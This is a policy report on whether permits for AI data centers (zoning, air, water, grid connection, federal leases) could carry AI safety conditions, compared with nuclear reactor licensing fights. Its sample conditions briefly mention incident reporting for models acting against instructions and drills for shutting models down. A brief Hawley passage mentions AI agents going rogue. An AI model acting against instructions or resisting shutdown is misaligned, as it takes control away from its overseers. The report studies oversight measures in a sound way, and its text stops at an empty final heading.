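# Using Infrastructure Permits to Impose AI Safety Requirements, Judged Against Nuclear Licensing Fights

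## What approvals does a large AI data center need, and how can they carry conditions?

A frontier AI data center is a complex of buildings full of specialized chips that can train or run AI models at or near the state of the art. Like any large industrial plant, it needs approvals from several levels of government, covering its land use, its generators' exhaust, the water it draws and discharges, and its connection to the grid. Officials often attach permit conditions, which are requirements the holder must meet to get or keep an approval. For data centers, these usually cover matters such as noise and water. Some people who worry about advanced AI would like approvals to also carry conditions about the safety of the models trained or run there.

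From the 1960s on, opponents of nuclear power in the United States used reactor licensing hearings and other permits to press for safer plants, or for no plants at all. They won some safety changes, delayed or ended some projects, and provoked a backlash. Whether using data center permits to impose AI safety requirements would go the same way depends heavily on what each kind of approval lets an official ask for, and when.

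A 500-megawatt data center campus would use about as much electricity as 400,000 American homes. According to *Environmental Permitting for AI Data Centers* (Arensberg, McIntosh and Sandick, 2026), projects of this size typically need overlapping federal, state and local authorizations, and the mix depends on the site, the design and the resources affected. The approvals could plausibly come in the following order, though developers usually pursue several at once.

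| Approval | Who decides | When, relative to spending | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezoning or conditional use permit | City council, county board or zoning board | Before construction, with most of the budget unspent | The zoning body can revoke a conditional permit if the holder breaks its terms; undoing a rezoning takes a new vote |
| Air permit for turbines and backup generators | State or local air agency, under federal law | Before the generators go in; the building shell may already stand | Fines and orders; the agency can terminate an operating permit for cause |
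| Water supply and discharge permits | State water agency; the city for its own pipes and sewers | Before the site draws or discharges cooling water | Federal discharge permits last at most five years, and the agency can end them early for violations |
| Interconnection and electricity contract | Utility and grid operator, under state and federal regulators | Application early; large payments before power flows | By the terms of the contract, usually for breach |
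| Certificate of occupancy | Local building official | After nearly all the construction spending | The official can revoke it for code violations |

### Zoning and the room to bargain

Zoning comes early because it determines whether a data center may be built on the land at all. The National League of Cities' *Community Strategies to Address Data Center Development and Operation* (2025), a fact sheet from the association of US municipal governments, describes the usual routes. Where the code allows a use by right, an official checks the plans against the written requirements and issues the permit if they comply, with no public hearing or discretion. A conditional use permit is a case-by-case approval, with conditions, for a use that the code does not allow automatically. It typically requires a public hearing and the consent of a zoning board or commission. Special exceptions and special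 use permits work in much the same way. In a rezoning, the elected council or board changes the land's zoning category.

Officials can bargain over conditions only when approval is discretionary. A developer with a right to build has no reason to offer anything in exchange for permission. If officials may lawfully refuse a project or agree on terms, the developer has a reason to accept conditions such as a quieter cooling system or a cap on water use. *Establish Conditional Use Permits*, a guide for local governments from AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that by-right zoning prevents a city from attaching conditions. It recommends that the city first write data centers into its code as a separate use that always needs a conditional permit. The guide would apply this requirement to expansions too, so officials could bargain again over each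 new phase of a campus.

Several counties now require special approval for at least some data centers. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the densest cluster of data centers in the world, began requiring special exception approval in its industrial districts in March 2025, according to the county's *Phase 1* project plan, though the board exempted certain applications it had already accepted. Neighboring Fairfax County still allows data centers by right in some zones but requires special review for buildings above 80,000 square feet in industrial districts. In North Dakota, Mercer County's *Data Center Ordinance* (2026) requires a conditional use permit and then a separate development permit for a data center in the industrial district. DLA Piper's *Data center development* (2026), a note from a law firm that advises developers, treats discretionary review as normal for large campuses, so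 the 500-megawatt developer should expect a hearing.

The two kinds of approval are not always distinct in practice. Paris, Texas, lists data centers as a permitted use in some districts and requires a specific use permit in others. Even where they are a permitted use, the city bars its staff from approving an application unless the developer shows that the project fits the city's comprehensive plan, and deciding whether it fits takes some judgment.

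Whoever decides on a permit may consider mainly the building's effects on its surroundings. The AI Now guide lists conditions on water, energy, noise, jobs, displacement of residents and continuing transparency after approval, but none on the AI models inside. City of St. Louis' *Armory Innovation Data Center Project Conditional Use Permit Provisions* (2026) set nine areas of mandatory compliance, with the stated purpose of easing the project's demands on city resources, infrastructure and the surrounding community. Codes often contain broader language. The Paris criteria include a showing that the project will not harm "the public health, safety, or general welfare", and an advocate of AI safety conditions would rely on those words, though courts limit how broadly they can be read.

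A local government can also revoke a conditional permit at any time in the life of the property if the holder fails to meet its conditions, according to AI Now Institute's *Establish Conditional Use Permitting for Data Centers*. Cities can bargain by contract as well, using tax breaks as leverage. In a development agreement, New Albany, Ohio, gave a data center developer a 15-year, 100 percent property tax abatement, and the developer promised stormwater work, scholarships and cultural programs in return.

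After zoning, the developer usually needs site plan approval and reviews of traffic, drainage and utilities, according to *Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations* from AGC, the construction industry's trade association. These steps are mostly technical.

### Air and water

The campus needs backup generators wherever it gets its power, and some developers also install gas turbines to avoid waiting for the grid. Because both pollute, they can bring the site under the Clean Air Act's New Source Review program, which requires a large source of pollution to get a permit before construction. Whether a source is large depends on how much it could emit, not how much it actually emits. Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* explains that developers commonly avoid the heavier review by accepting a federally enforceable limit that keeps potential emissions below the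 threshold, which makes the site a "synthetic minor source". Developers therefore already accept limits on running hours in exchange for a quicker permit.

The best-known case is in Memphis, where xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed 35 portable gas turbines to help power a supercomputer in a Black neighborhood that was already heavily polluted, according to Legal Planet's *Data Center Permitting*, a guide by the Berkeley law professor Dan Farber. After a public fight, the local authority issued a permit for 15 turbines until 2027, with total emissions under 100 tons a year, the threshold for full review in areas that fail federal air standards. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later ruled that such temporary turbines need federal air permits, and Tom's Hardware judged that developers could no longer rely on looser local rules. By May 2026, however, the EPA was considering whether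 to class some portable units as mobile sources, which could spare them the stricter permits, according to the law firm Frantz Ward's *EPA Moving to Regulate Data Center Turbines as “Mobile Sources”* (2026).

An air agency considers tons of pollutant, control equipment and local air quality, and has no obvious reason to ask what AI models the electricity will be used to train. Its leverage over the developer is also shrinking. EPA guidance from September 2025, summarized in Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*, lets builders put up foundations, structural steel and outer walls before they receive a permit, though not the generators or their foundations. EPA (2026) proposed in May to write a similar rule into its regulations. NRDC's *Help Stop Data Centers from Polluting Your Air*, an environmental group's campaign letter against the proposal,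 argues that once a developer has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a half-finished plant, regulators come under overwhelming pressure to approve it. The letter offers no cases, but the same worry about sunk costs, money that can't be recovered if the project stops, recurs throughout the nuclear record.

Data centers often rely on minor-source permits for their generators, and a separate EPA proposal would end the federal requirement that states give notice and hold a hearing before issuing them, S&P Global reported. PBS News' *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark* (2026) warned that a plan of this kind would make it harder for residents to learn about a data center and comment on it. States could presumably still hold hearings.

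A data center's water use can require approvals from other agencies. State law generally governs how much water a site may take, and the site may need a permit to take it. Legal Planet reports that Google's data centers near one Oregon city used more than 355 million gallons in 2021. Cooling water picks up dissolved solids and chloride as it recirculates, so the operator may have to treat it before it enters a city sewer, or get a discharge permit to return it to a river. The agencies weigh water supply, other users and pollutants. If the developer also wants to fill wetlands, it needs a federal permit, which triggers federal environmental review. A July 2025 executive order told agencies to find ways to exempt large data centers from such review.

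### Power, and the last signature

A data center can't run without power, so interconnection, the approval and physical work that connect a large user to the grid, is perhaps the strongest point of leverage among these approvals. The developer applies to a utility, and engineers study how the new demand would affect the network. The parties then sign a contract that sets out who pays for new lines and what happens if the data center uses less power than it promised. State utility commissions oversee retail service, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission.

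The federal rules were still changing at the end of 2026. In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy directed FERC to consider new rules for large loads, which FERC generally defines as demand above 20 megawatts, one twenty-fifth of this campus's demand. FERC declined to write one national rule and in June 2026 told regional grid operators to draft their own (Goldberg, 2026, *FERC Orders Revisions Of Data Center Grid Access Policies*). In October it rejected most of an earlier plan from PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 mostly eastern states. The plan would have curtailed supply to large users that did not bring matching new generation, and FERC objected that it intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November PJM proposed studying new loads and new power plants together in a single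 one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

Grid officials weigh reliability, cost and equal treatment of customers, but their terms can decide whether a project goes ahead. *Microsoft, PowerHouse Hillwood dispute data center service agreements* (Howland, 2026) describes a developer's accusation that the utility ComEd was using its monopoly to block an Illinois data center. A curtailment rule, which can force a data center to cut its power use, is probably the closest thing in today's data center regulation to an off switch controlled by an outside party, although grid operators want it to manage peak demand, not to control AI systems.

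The certificate of occupancy comes last. A local building official inspects the finished structure against the building, fire and electrical codes and, if it passes, allows it to be occupied. The official holds no hearing and has little discretion. Under the model code that most US jurisdictions have adopted, the official can later revoke the certificate if the building violates a local ordinance. In practice, the certificate is mainly useful to a city as a chance to check that the developer has kept promises made at the zoning stage.

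### Five sample conditions

Proposals for AI safety rules vary a great deal. The following five make a fair test of what an approval could hold.

1. **Site and model-weight security.** The operator protects the buildings and networks against intruders and insiders, and above all protects the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The aim is to prevent theft: whoever copies the weights has the model, and can strip out its safeguards.
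2. **Disclosure of the developer and computing capacity.** The applicant names the company that will use the chips and states how much computing power the site will hold. Otherwise a government may not know that someone is training a very capable model within its borders, and cannot oversee or prepare for it.
3. **Outside evaluation before release.** Independent testers examine a new model for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, before the developer offers it to the public. This guards against the release of a model whose dangers its developer missed or played down.
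4. **Incident reporting.** The operator tells a public authority, within a set time, about security breaches and about serious cases of a model acting against instructions. The harm here is repetition, when one company hides a failure and others walk into it.
5. **A tested ability to shut down on order.** The operator can halt training or cut off a running model when an authority with the power to do so demands it, and proves this in drills. The condition is for an emergency in which a model is causing damage and nobody has practiced stopping it.

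Permit conditions on site security and shutdown drills fit fairly well with the fire and emergency plans that local officials already review. Conditions requiring model evaluations do not, because they apply to software that can be moved off the site in an afternoon, and none of the bodies in the table employs people to judge the results.

### How the United States licensed a reactor

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) licensed US nuclear reactors until 1975, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done so since. The plants that opponents fought in those decades needed a federal construction permit before building and a federal operating licence before running. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, the utility first submitted a safety analysis covering the design, the site and hypothetical accidents. Agency staff reviewed it, an independent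 committee of reactor experts gave its own advice, and from the 1970s the staff also prepared an environmental impact statement. For the operating licence, the utility filed a final safety analysis, and the staff and the committee reviewed the plant again.

A public hearing came between the staff's review and the construction permit. Congress made the hearing mandatory in 1957, a requirement that *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Burns, 2023) reconsiders. A three-member licensing board presided, with a lawyer as chair and two technically trained members. Anyone could make a statement, but a person, group or government that wanted to argue the case had to become a party to the hearing, called an intervenor, by showing that the decision could affect its interests. Intervenors then submitted contentions, which are specific objections for the board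 to decide. General opposition to nuclear power was not enough. Under the NRC's current criteria, which it tightened in 1989, a contention must identify the legal or factual issue, explain its basis, fall within the scope of the case, bear on a finding the agency must make, and include supporting facts or expert opinion. The procedure is still in use. In August 2025 a Texas environmental group, San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper, requested a hearing on the safety and environmental effects of a proposed advanced reactor, according to an NRC filing.

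At the operating licence stage, the law required a hearing only if someone with an affected interest asked for one. Opponents did ask, and by then the utility had built most of the plant. In 1989 the NRC added the option of a combined licence, which joins the construction and operating approvals. The main hearing takes place before construction, and a hearing before fuel loading is limited to whether the finished plant meets criteria set in advance. The anti-nuclear group NIRS still maintained in a guide for local activists that "a determined and knowledgeable public can affect nuclear licensing decisions".

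Reactor licensing is a closer comparison for data center permits than nuclear weapons are, because it involved private companies, expensive plants that could not be moved, public bodies that could refuse approval, and outsiders with a legal right to be heard. The main difference is that reactor licensing boards dealt with the hazard itself, radiation, whereas the county boards and air agencies that approve data centers regulate land use and air pollution rather than AI risks.

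AI governance scholars have mostly studied parts of nuclear history other than licensing fights. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and sorts them into four areas: the early development of transformative technologies, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Reactor regulation appears in the last area, where researchers draw on nuclear power for ideas about risk management, independent audits, liability and incident reporting, and treat the NRC as a possible blueprint for an AI regulator. Hatz's account of these works doesn't mention intervenors, contested hearings or opponents' use of permits. This is fair evidence of neglect, but a work in the set may touch on hearings in passing, and Hatz's search relied on terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "nuclear governance", which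 would tend to miss a law review article on reactor licensing.

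## Has any government tied AI safety requirements to land, power or permits?

The United States is the one government that has, and its policy lasted 190 days. In January 2025 President Biden ordered two federal departments to include security and model-evaluation terms in leases of federal land for AI data centers. President Trump revoked the order that July, before the Energy Department had invited bids for any site. Since then, members of Congress have proposed halting data center construction until AI safety laws exist, and a think tank has proposed faster permits in exchange for tighter security. Many states and localities have paused data centers or tried to, but those disputes are mostly about electricity bills, water, noise and secrecy.

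### Executive Order 14141

Biden signed the executive order *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office. It directed the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three sites on their own land where private companies could build and run frontier AI data centers by the end of 2027. As landlord, the government could ask tenants for things that no permitting statute covers. A company that disliked the terms could build on private land instead.

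In their applications, companies had to describe the frontier training they planned to do at the site and propose security measures, including rules on personnel and access to materials. The departments would weigh those measures along with financing, labor standards, electricity costs and a dozen other criteria. Section 4(h) listed ten terms for the leases, three of which bear directly on AI safety.

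To guard against theft and sabotage, term (iv) required tenants to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security. The standards had to protect model weights as well as buildings and equipment. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI Safety Institute, the federal body then responsible for testing advanced models, would choose suitable existing standards and write new guidelines for frontier training. A separate provision gave the Defense Department a year to issue rules protecting the computing hardware on its sites, with penalties for violations. The Energy Department was to impose much the same rules on its own sites.

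Under term (v), any company that owned or operated a frontier data center on the land had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute "to facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" of its models. The term covered models that anyone developed, acquired, modified, ran or stored at the site, so a company could not avoid the requirement by training a model on federal land and moving the weights elsewhere, or by training elsewhere and only running the model there. But the order set no particular test, did not require evaluation before release, and gave the institute no power to block a model that did badly. Such memoranda usually record intentions, so the lease would perhaps have required little more than signing one.

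Term (vii) called for regular assessments of the models' implications for national security. It also committed tenants to offer the government those models for military and intelligence work, on terms no worse than market rates. The clause was meant at least as much to give the government use of the models as to guard against their dangers.

Set against the five sample conditions, the order was strong on security, partial on disclosure and evaluation, and nearly silent on the rest.

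| Sample condition | What the order called for | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Site and model-weight security | Federal security standards covering weights; hardware rules with penalties | The agencies still had to choose the standards |
| Disclosure of the developer and computing capacity | A plan for the training work; reports on investors | Any express duty to state computing capacity |
| Outside evaluation before release | A memorandum on evaluating models; recurring national-security assessments | A deadline before release, and a power to stop one |
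| Incident reporting | No lease term, though some federal security standards carry reporting duties of their own | A duty to report a model that acts against instructions |
| Tested ability to shut down on order | No lease term | The whole condition |

The departments could also drop terms where their legal authority, or their own view of national security and the public interest, did not allow them. The remaining terms would have been expensive for tenants, who had to buy enough new clean power to match their consumption hour by hour, pay fair market value for the land, plan to offer spare computing capacity to startups, and either buy some American-made chips or work toward using them.

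### How the order ended

Trump revoked it on July 23, 2025 with Executive Order 14318, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The revocation takes up a single sentence of the new order. The administration justified it in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), by pointing to "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The revoked order did have demanding clean-power rules, but the revocation also removed its security and evaluation terms, which had nothing to do with climate, and the new order did not replace them.

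Under the new order, data center projects that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, or whose sponsors commit at least $500 million, can seek loans, grants, tax incentives, faster environmental reviews and federal land. The order requires no commitment from developers about their models in return. Its only security condition on leasing concerns the protection of military bases.

The timetable makes it very unlikely that anyone signed a lease under Biden's order. The order called for bidding to open by the end of March 2025 and for winners to be chosen by the end of June. The Energy Department, by then under Trump, issued a request for information in April and named four possible sites in July, according to ExchangeMonitor's *RadWaste & Materials Monitor Vol. 18 No. 34*. Bidding for the first site, Idaho National Laboratory, opened in early September, about seven weeks after the order was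 revoked. The law firm Perkins Coie dates the requests for bids for Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina to September 30, and the one for Paducah in Kentucky to October 31. The Defense Department had the same deadlines, and there is no evidence that it signed a lease either.

The Energy Department's requests centered on money, power and speed. It wanted proposals that combined data centers with their own energy supply, either at once or in phases. According to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, it sought well-capitalized developers in Idaho who could bring data center operators and energy companies together. For Oak Ridge, the Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) cited Trump's order as part of its basis and attached a draft ground lease. The sites are nuclear laboratories and former weapons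 plants, so the leases will probably include some rules on physical security. But Trump's order does not instruct the department to have anyone test the tenants' models, so such a term would have to come out of lease negotiations.

Those negotiations have gone slowly. Idaho National Laboratory had suggested that the department could choose partners by the end of 2025, but in July 2026 the department was only starting talks with the contractor Amentum over a phased lease at Savannah River, for a data center with 2 gigawatts of its own generation, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). That month the department also announced a partnership in western Kentucky, and its *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) emphasized 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones. At Oak Ridge the department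 decided not to accept the proposals it had solicited and turned its attention to Kentucky and Ohio, according to Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (2026).

A president can cancel a predecessor's order, but a statute would have been harder to undo. The AI terms were also vulnerable because they were bundled with clean-power and labor terms that the new administration had campaigned against. It is unclear whether a separate order on security alone would have survived, but the White House would have had less reason to revoke it.

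### A moratorium until Congress acts

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on March 25, 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a House version with the same title and main terms on June 24. Under the bills, nobody could start or continue building a new AI data center, or upgrade an existing one, until Congress passed certain laws. This would go further than an ordinary moratorium, which only pauses the approval process.

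Under the U.S. Senate's text of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a site counts as an AI data center if its peak demand exceeds 20 megawatts and it either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid. High rack power and liquid cooling are typical of sites built for AI chips. A site of any size also counts if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. Connected sites under common ownership count as one, so a developer couldn't avoid the ban by splitting a campus into small buildings.

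The pause would end only after Congress had enacted laws that ensure three things:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to make sure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten workers' well-being, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the economic gains from AI and robotics, and government policy prevents AI from displacing them from their jobs.
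- New data centers do not raise consumers' bills or harm the environment, receive no government subsidies, create union jobs, and go ahead only where the affected communities can approve or reject them.

Congress would also have to state expressly that the moratorium was over. Without that requirement, developers and opponents could have fought in court over whether a later AI law was good enough to let construction resume.

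The first item is the strongest AI safety requirement in any of these proposals because it would make release depend on the government's approval, where Biden's order asked only for cooperation with evaluators. But only Congress can satisfy it. An ordinary permit condition rewards applicants who comply, but under this bill a company that let outsiders test all its models still couldn't build. If the bill worked at all, it would be by giving companies that want to build a reason to lobby for an AI law. Critics could reply that it would give the same companies as strong a reason to lobby for repealing the moratorium.

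The bill has no terms on model weights, incident reports or shutdown. It would require the Energy Department to publish quarterly reports on every AI data center, covering water, energy, emissions, noise, cooling chemicals, wages, land and utility agreements, subsidies and the financial vehicles behind each site. The reports would not have to cover a site's computing capacity or the models that companies train there. The department could issue subpoenas, carry out inspections and make future permits depend on compliance.

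Section 4 is meant to stop the industry from moving abroad. The Commerce Department would have to prohibit exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI data centers to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the American pause. At the start, the ban would cover almost every country, since a qualifying country would need all of government approval of AI products, protection for workers and a local say over construction. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), presented the ban as a way to prevent a global race. The ban would also cut off American chipmakers' foreign sales, which would add them to the bill's opponents.

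The sponsors give both kinds of reason for the bill. Its findings quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, putting the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20 percent, and list calls by AI company heads for regulation or a slowdown. When Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill, she spoke of "existential harm" as well as deepfakes, surveillance and electric bills. At a November 17, 2026 press conference hosted by the environmental group Food & Water Watch, Representative Jim McGovern accused the White House of negligence on AI. Representative Chellie Pingree talked about energy prices, the grid, air and water, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

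Neither version has passed a committee. The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee. The House bill had nine cosponsors at introduction, according to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The House bill was still in the Energy and Commerce Committee in late August, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). In March, the Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, PBS, 2026). Democrats have since won both chambers, and McGovern is the senior Democrat on the committee that controls which bills reach the House floor. But the present bills expire with this Congress in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them, and a president who wants more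 data centers could veto them.

Republican interest in a pause comes from different concerns. In November 2026 Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called for a national data center moratorium, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Hawley also worries about AI safety. He opened an investigation of OpenAI after a July 2026 incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, and he pressed experts on who is liable when an AI agent goes rogue. But the GRID Act, the data center bill he introduced with Senator Richard Blumenthal in February, concerns electricity costs. It would make data centers bring their own power and disclose how much they use. Hawley has pursued AI safety through hearings and data centers through energy law, and most legislators have divided the subject the same way.

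### Trading speed for commitments

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposed in 2025 that federal agencies set up "special compute zones", regions where companies could build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, ten times the size of the 500-megawatt campus. The government would speed up permits and help finance new power plants. In return, AI developers and computing companies would commit to protecting their technology from foreign governments.

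The argument starts from a market failure. AI companies are racing each other, so a company that spends enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers risks falling behind one that doesn't. The public would bear much of the harm from the theft of a powerful model, so no single company has enough reason to prevent it. If every company that wants electricity quickly has to meet the same security requirements, none falls behind by meeting them.

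Fast power connections are good to bargain with because AI chips are expensive. By IFP's estimate, a data center built with Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over four years, while the electricity to run each chip cost only about 5 percent of that. A developer therefore loses far more from chips that sit idle while it waits for power than it could save on cheaper electricity. Any other body that controls the timing of power would also have a strong bargaining position, whether or not it cares about model security.

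IFP is specific about the commitments. Companies should comply with:

- the top level of the Defense Department's certification for contractors, which is designed for highly sophisticated attackers;
- the "optimal" level of a federal model for limiting who can reach sensitive data;
- the "high" baseline that the government uses for cloud services holding sensitive unclassified data;
- several NIST standards for secure software, sensitive data and cryptographic hardware.

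IFP concedes that these standards would not be enough to stop the best attackers. It therefore wants the government to help by testing sites with simulated attacks, screening staff, tracking equipment shipments and funding research on secure hardware.

The federal government has attached security terms to its money before. A 2009 program that paid for grid improvements required every recipient to have a cybersecurity plan, and the Commerce Department can take back semiconductor subsidies from a company that breaks their conditions. IFP would rely partly on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make loans and purchase agreements for national defense. Funding would give the government a simple penalty for a broken promise, while a zoning board often has no comparable penalty short of revoking the permit.

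The plan covers the first sample condition thoroughly but does not require the other four. IFP is concerned with theft by an adversary, and its plan would leave the developer free to release a dangerous model of its own. The plan also conflicts with using local permits as leverage. IFP argues that the Defense Production Act could allow the federal government to override zoning restrictions and state environmental rules. If it did, a county that hoped to bargain over AI safety would lose its say, and a federal security agreement would take its place.

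While Biden's order was still in force, IFP criticized its security requirements as too weak and its permitting plan as too limited. IFP also considered the clean-power requirement a handicap, because gas turbines were the main near-term option. Trump's order dropped that requirement and offered federal land, financing and shorter reviews, much as IFP had wanted, but left out the security commitments that were supposed to come in return.

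Pennsylvania offers a similar bargain for other purposes. In early 2026, Governor Josh Shapiro announced the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) Standards, which are unrelated to Hawley's bill. Developers get tax credits and help getting permits quickly if they supply or pay for their own power, deal openly with the host community, hire and train local workers, and protect the environment, especially water. None of the four commitments covers the AI models run in the data centers.

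### State and local pauses

Sanders's office counted more than 100 communities that had enacted moratoria on data centers by March 2026, and 12 states that were considering them. New York's July 2026 order applies to data centers of at least 50 megawatts and lasts up to a year. Maine's legislature passed a pause, but the governor vetoed it. Texas froze approvals for grid connections. New York's order applies based on how much electricity a site would draw, so it treats a site that trains frontier models like any other large data center.

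Supporters who have said what would end a pause have set terms that protect neighbors and customers. Senator Raphael Warnock called for a statewide moratorium in Georgia after meeting people who live near a proposed OpenAI data center. As Newsweek describes the proposal, the state would exempt projects that raise no one's water or electricity bills, cause no air, water or noise pollution, and involve no secrecy agreements or sweetheart deals. OpenAI could meet all of these terms without changing how it builds or tests its models, and the same terms would apply to a data center full of ordinary servers.

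A freeze on grid connections can end in much the same way. The utility AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data center connections, then lifted the moratorium in July 2025 when it adopted separate rates for data centers. Those rates settled the dispute, which was over who pays for the grid.

The fullest collection of local and state measures is the AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026), which Kate Brennan and Alli Finn wrote with help from dozens of community groups. More than 40 organizations endorsed its local and state recommendations. Its stated aim is "stopping, slowing, and restricting" data center development, and it notes that rules on water, energy or air can be used to limit a project's effects or to block it. It recommends statewide pauses over local ones because a county moratorium may push a developer into the next county, and a new data center can raise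 electricity bills across a region.

The toolkit does have a local chapter on protecting people from AI harms. It would restrict the AI that city agencies use to decide who gets health care or unemployment benefits, and give residents a right to appeal those decisions. It would ban police use of facial recognition, and it would ban software that landlords use to coordinate rents, as Jersey City, Philadelphia, Minneapolis and San Francisco have done. It would also attach conditions when a city buys AI products. These measures all govern how AI is used within the city. None sets conditions on a data center's permit or addresses a dangerous model that a company trains in one county and releases to the world.

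No known permit or ordinance includes an AI safety term. There is none in the St. Louis permit provisions, the data center rules of Loudoun County, Mercer County or Paris, Texas, the local measures that AI Now cites as examples, or the Georgia proposal. More than 100 local moratoria are in force, and a clause in one of them could easily have gone unnoticed. But a city that required model evaluations from a major developer would probably have made national news.

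States can also impose AI safety rules on developers directly. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, wherever their chips are. By contrast, AB 1577, a California data center bill, would as introduced make monthly reports on energy, water, waste heat and on-site generation a condition of permitting.

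Of the local demands, disclosure comes closest to the sample conditions. AI Now wants states to require the names of every company involved in a project, including the operator, end user, financiers and any shell companies, and to bar developers from withholding them as trade secrets. It would also forbid local governments to sign nondisclosure agreements with developers. Of 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center, 25 had signed one. A state that adopted these rules would learn which AI company was coming and how much electricity it would use, and an expert could estimate the computing capacity from the electricity use. AI Now wants this information so that residents can judge a project before officials approve it, but an AI safety regulator would need much of it too.

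## When did nuclear intervenors win safety changes?

Intervenors won changes to plants or to federal rules in at least four well-documented cases between 1971 and 1988. Palisades, in Michigan, got cooling towers. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tightened its emergency cooling rule for every US power reactor. Byron, in Illinois, got its licence only after a second hearing on the quality of its construction, and the owner of Comanche Peak, in Texas, redesigned much of the plant. The owner of Diablo Canyon, in California, strengthened its buildings against earthquakes, but it is harder to show that intervenors caused this. A licensing board refused an operating licence outright in only one of the five cases, and that refusal lasted less than a year. More often, a utility gave way because delay cost more than the concession, or a hearing revealed doubts that the regulator's own experts already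 held.

### Palisades: cooling towers for a licence

Opponents of Palisades, on the eastern shore of Lake Michigan, first objected to its discharge of warm water. Power plants have to condense steam after it leaves the turbines, and most did this with water from the nearest lake or river, which they returned 10 to 20 degrees Fahrenheit warmer. The heat can harm fish and upset the balance of aquatic life. Nuclear plants need about 50 percent more cooling water than fossil-fuel plants of the same size. Cooling towers release most of the heat into the air instead, but utilities in the 1960s resisted the expense.

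The AEC refused to make them pay it. The agency held that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let it regulate only radiation hazards, and the Justice Department and federal courts agreed, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's short history of its work. County boards that approve data centers are in a similar position with AI models.

Intervenors won concessions from Consumers Power Company by delaying a finished plant, according to *Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992), written by the NRC's official historian with full access to its records. In June 1970 they asked the licensing board to deny the company a low-power operating licence. Their lawyer, Myron Cherry, argued that the AEC had a duty to regulate waste heat and that its radiation limits were out of date. He didn't have to win either argument, because the plant stood idle as long as the hearings went on. In March 1971 the company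 agreed to build cooling towers and to almost eliminate liquid radioactive discharges into the adjacent lake, and the intervenors dropped their case.

A local newspaper put the plant's pollution control equipment, including the towers, at $15 million, or more than $94 million in 2023 dollars, according to *A People's History of Palisades Atomic Reactor* (2024) by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear. The regulator's staff concluded in their environmental statement, in the NRC's files, that running the plant without towers would harm a small fraction of nearby aquatic life and have little significance for the lake as a whole. They also recorded that the company had committed to towers in its agreement with the intervenors. The intervenors had therefore won something that the regulator did not consider important and believed it could not order. A later NRC review found that the towers sharply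 reduced the water the plant took from the lake, and that the new waste system reduced the plant's radioactive releases.

Other utilities were adding cooling equipment at about the same time. Florida Power and Light agreed to dig a 4,000-acre system of cooling canals at Turkey Point after two years of negotiations and court rulings. By 1971 most nuclear plants planned or under construction on inland waters included cooling towers or ponds. Congress had also passed a law in 1970 requiring applicants for federal licences to show they would meet state water standards.

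Even so, Palisades might well have opened without towers. Commonwealth Edison fought off a lawsuit and a public campaign over its Zion reactors, on the same lake, and built them without towers. Walker attributes the industry's change of mind largely to utilities finding that litigation, postponed plants and lost public esteem hurt them more than building towers did. If he is right, intervenors deserve some credit even for towers at plants where nobody intervened.

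### The core cooling hearings

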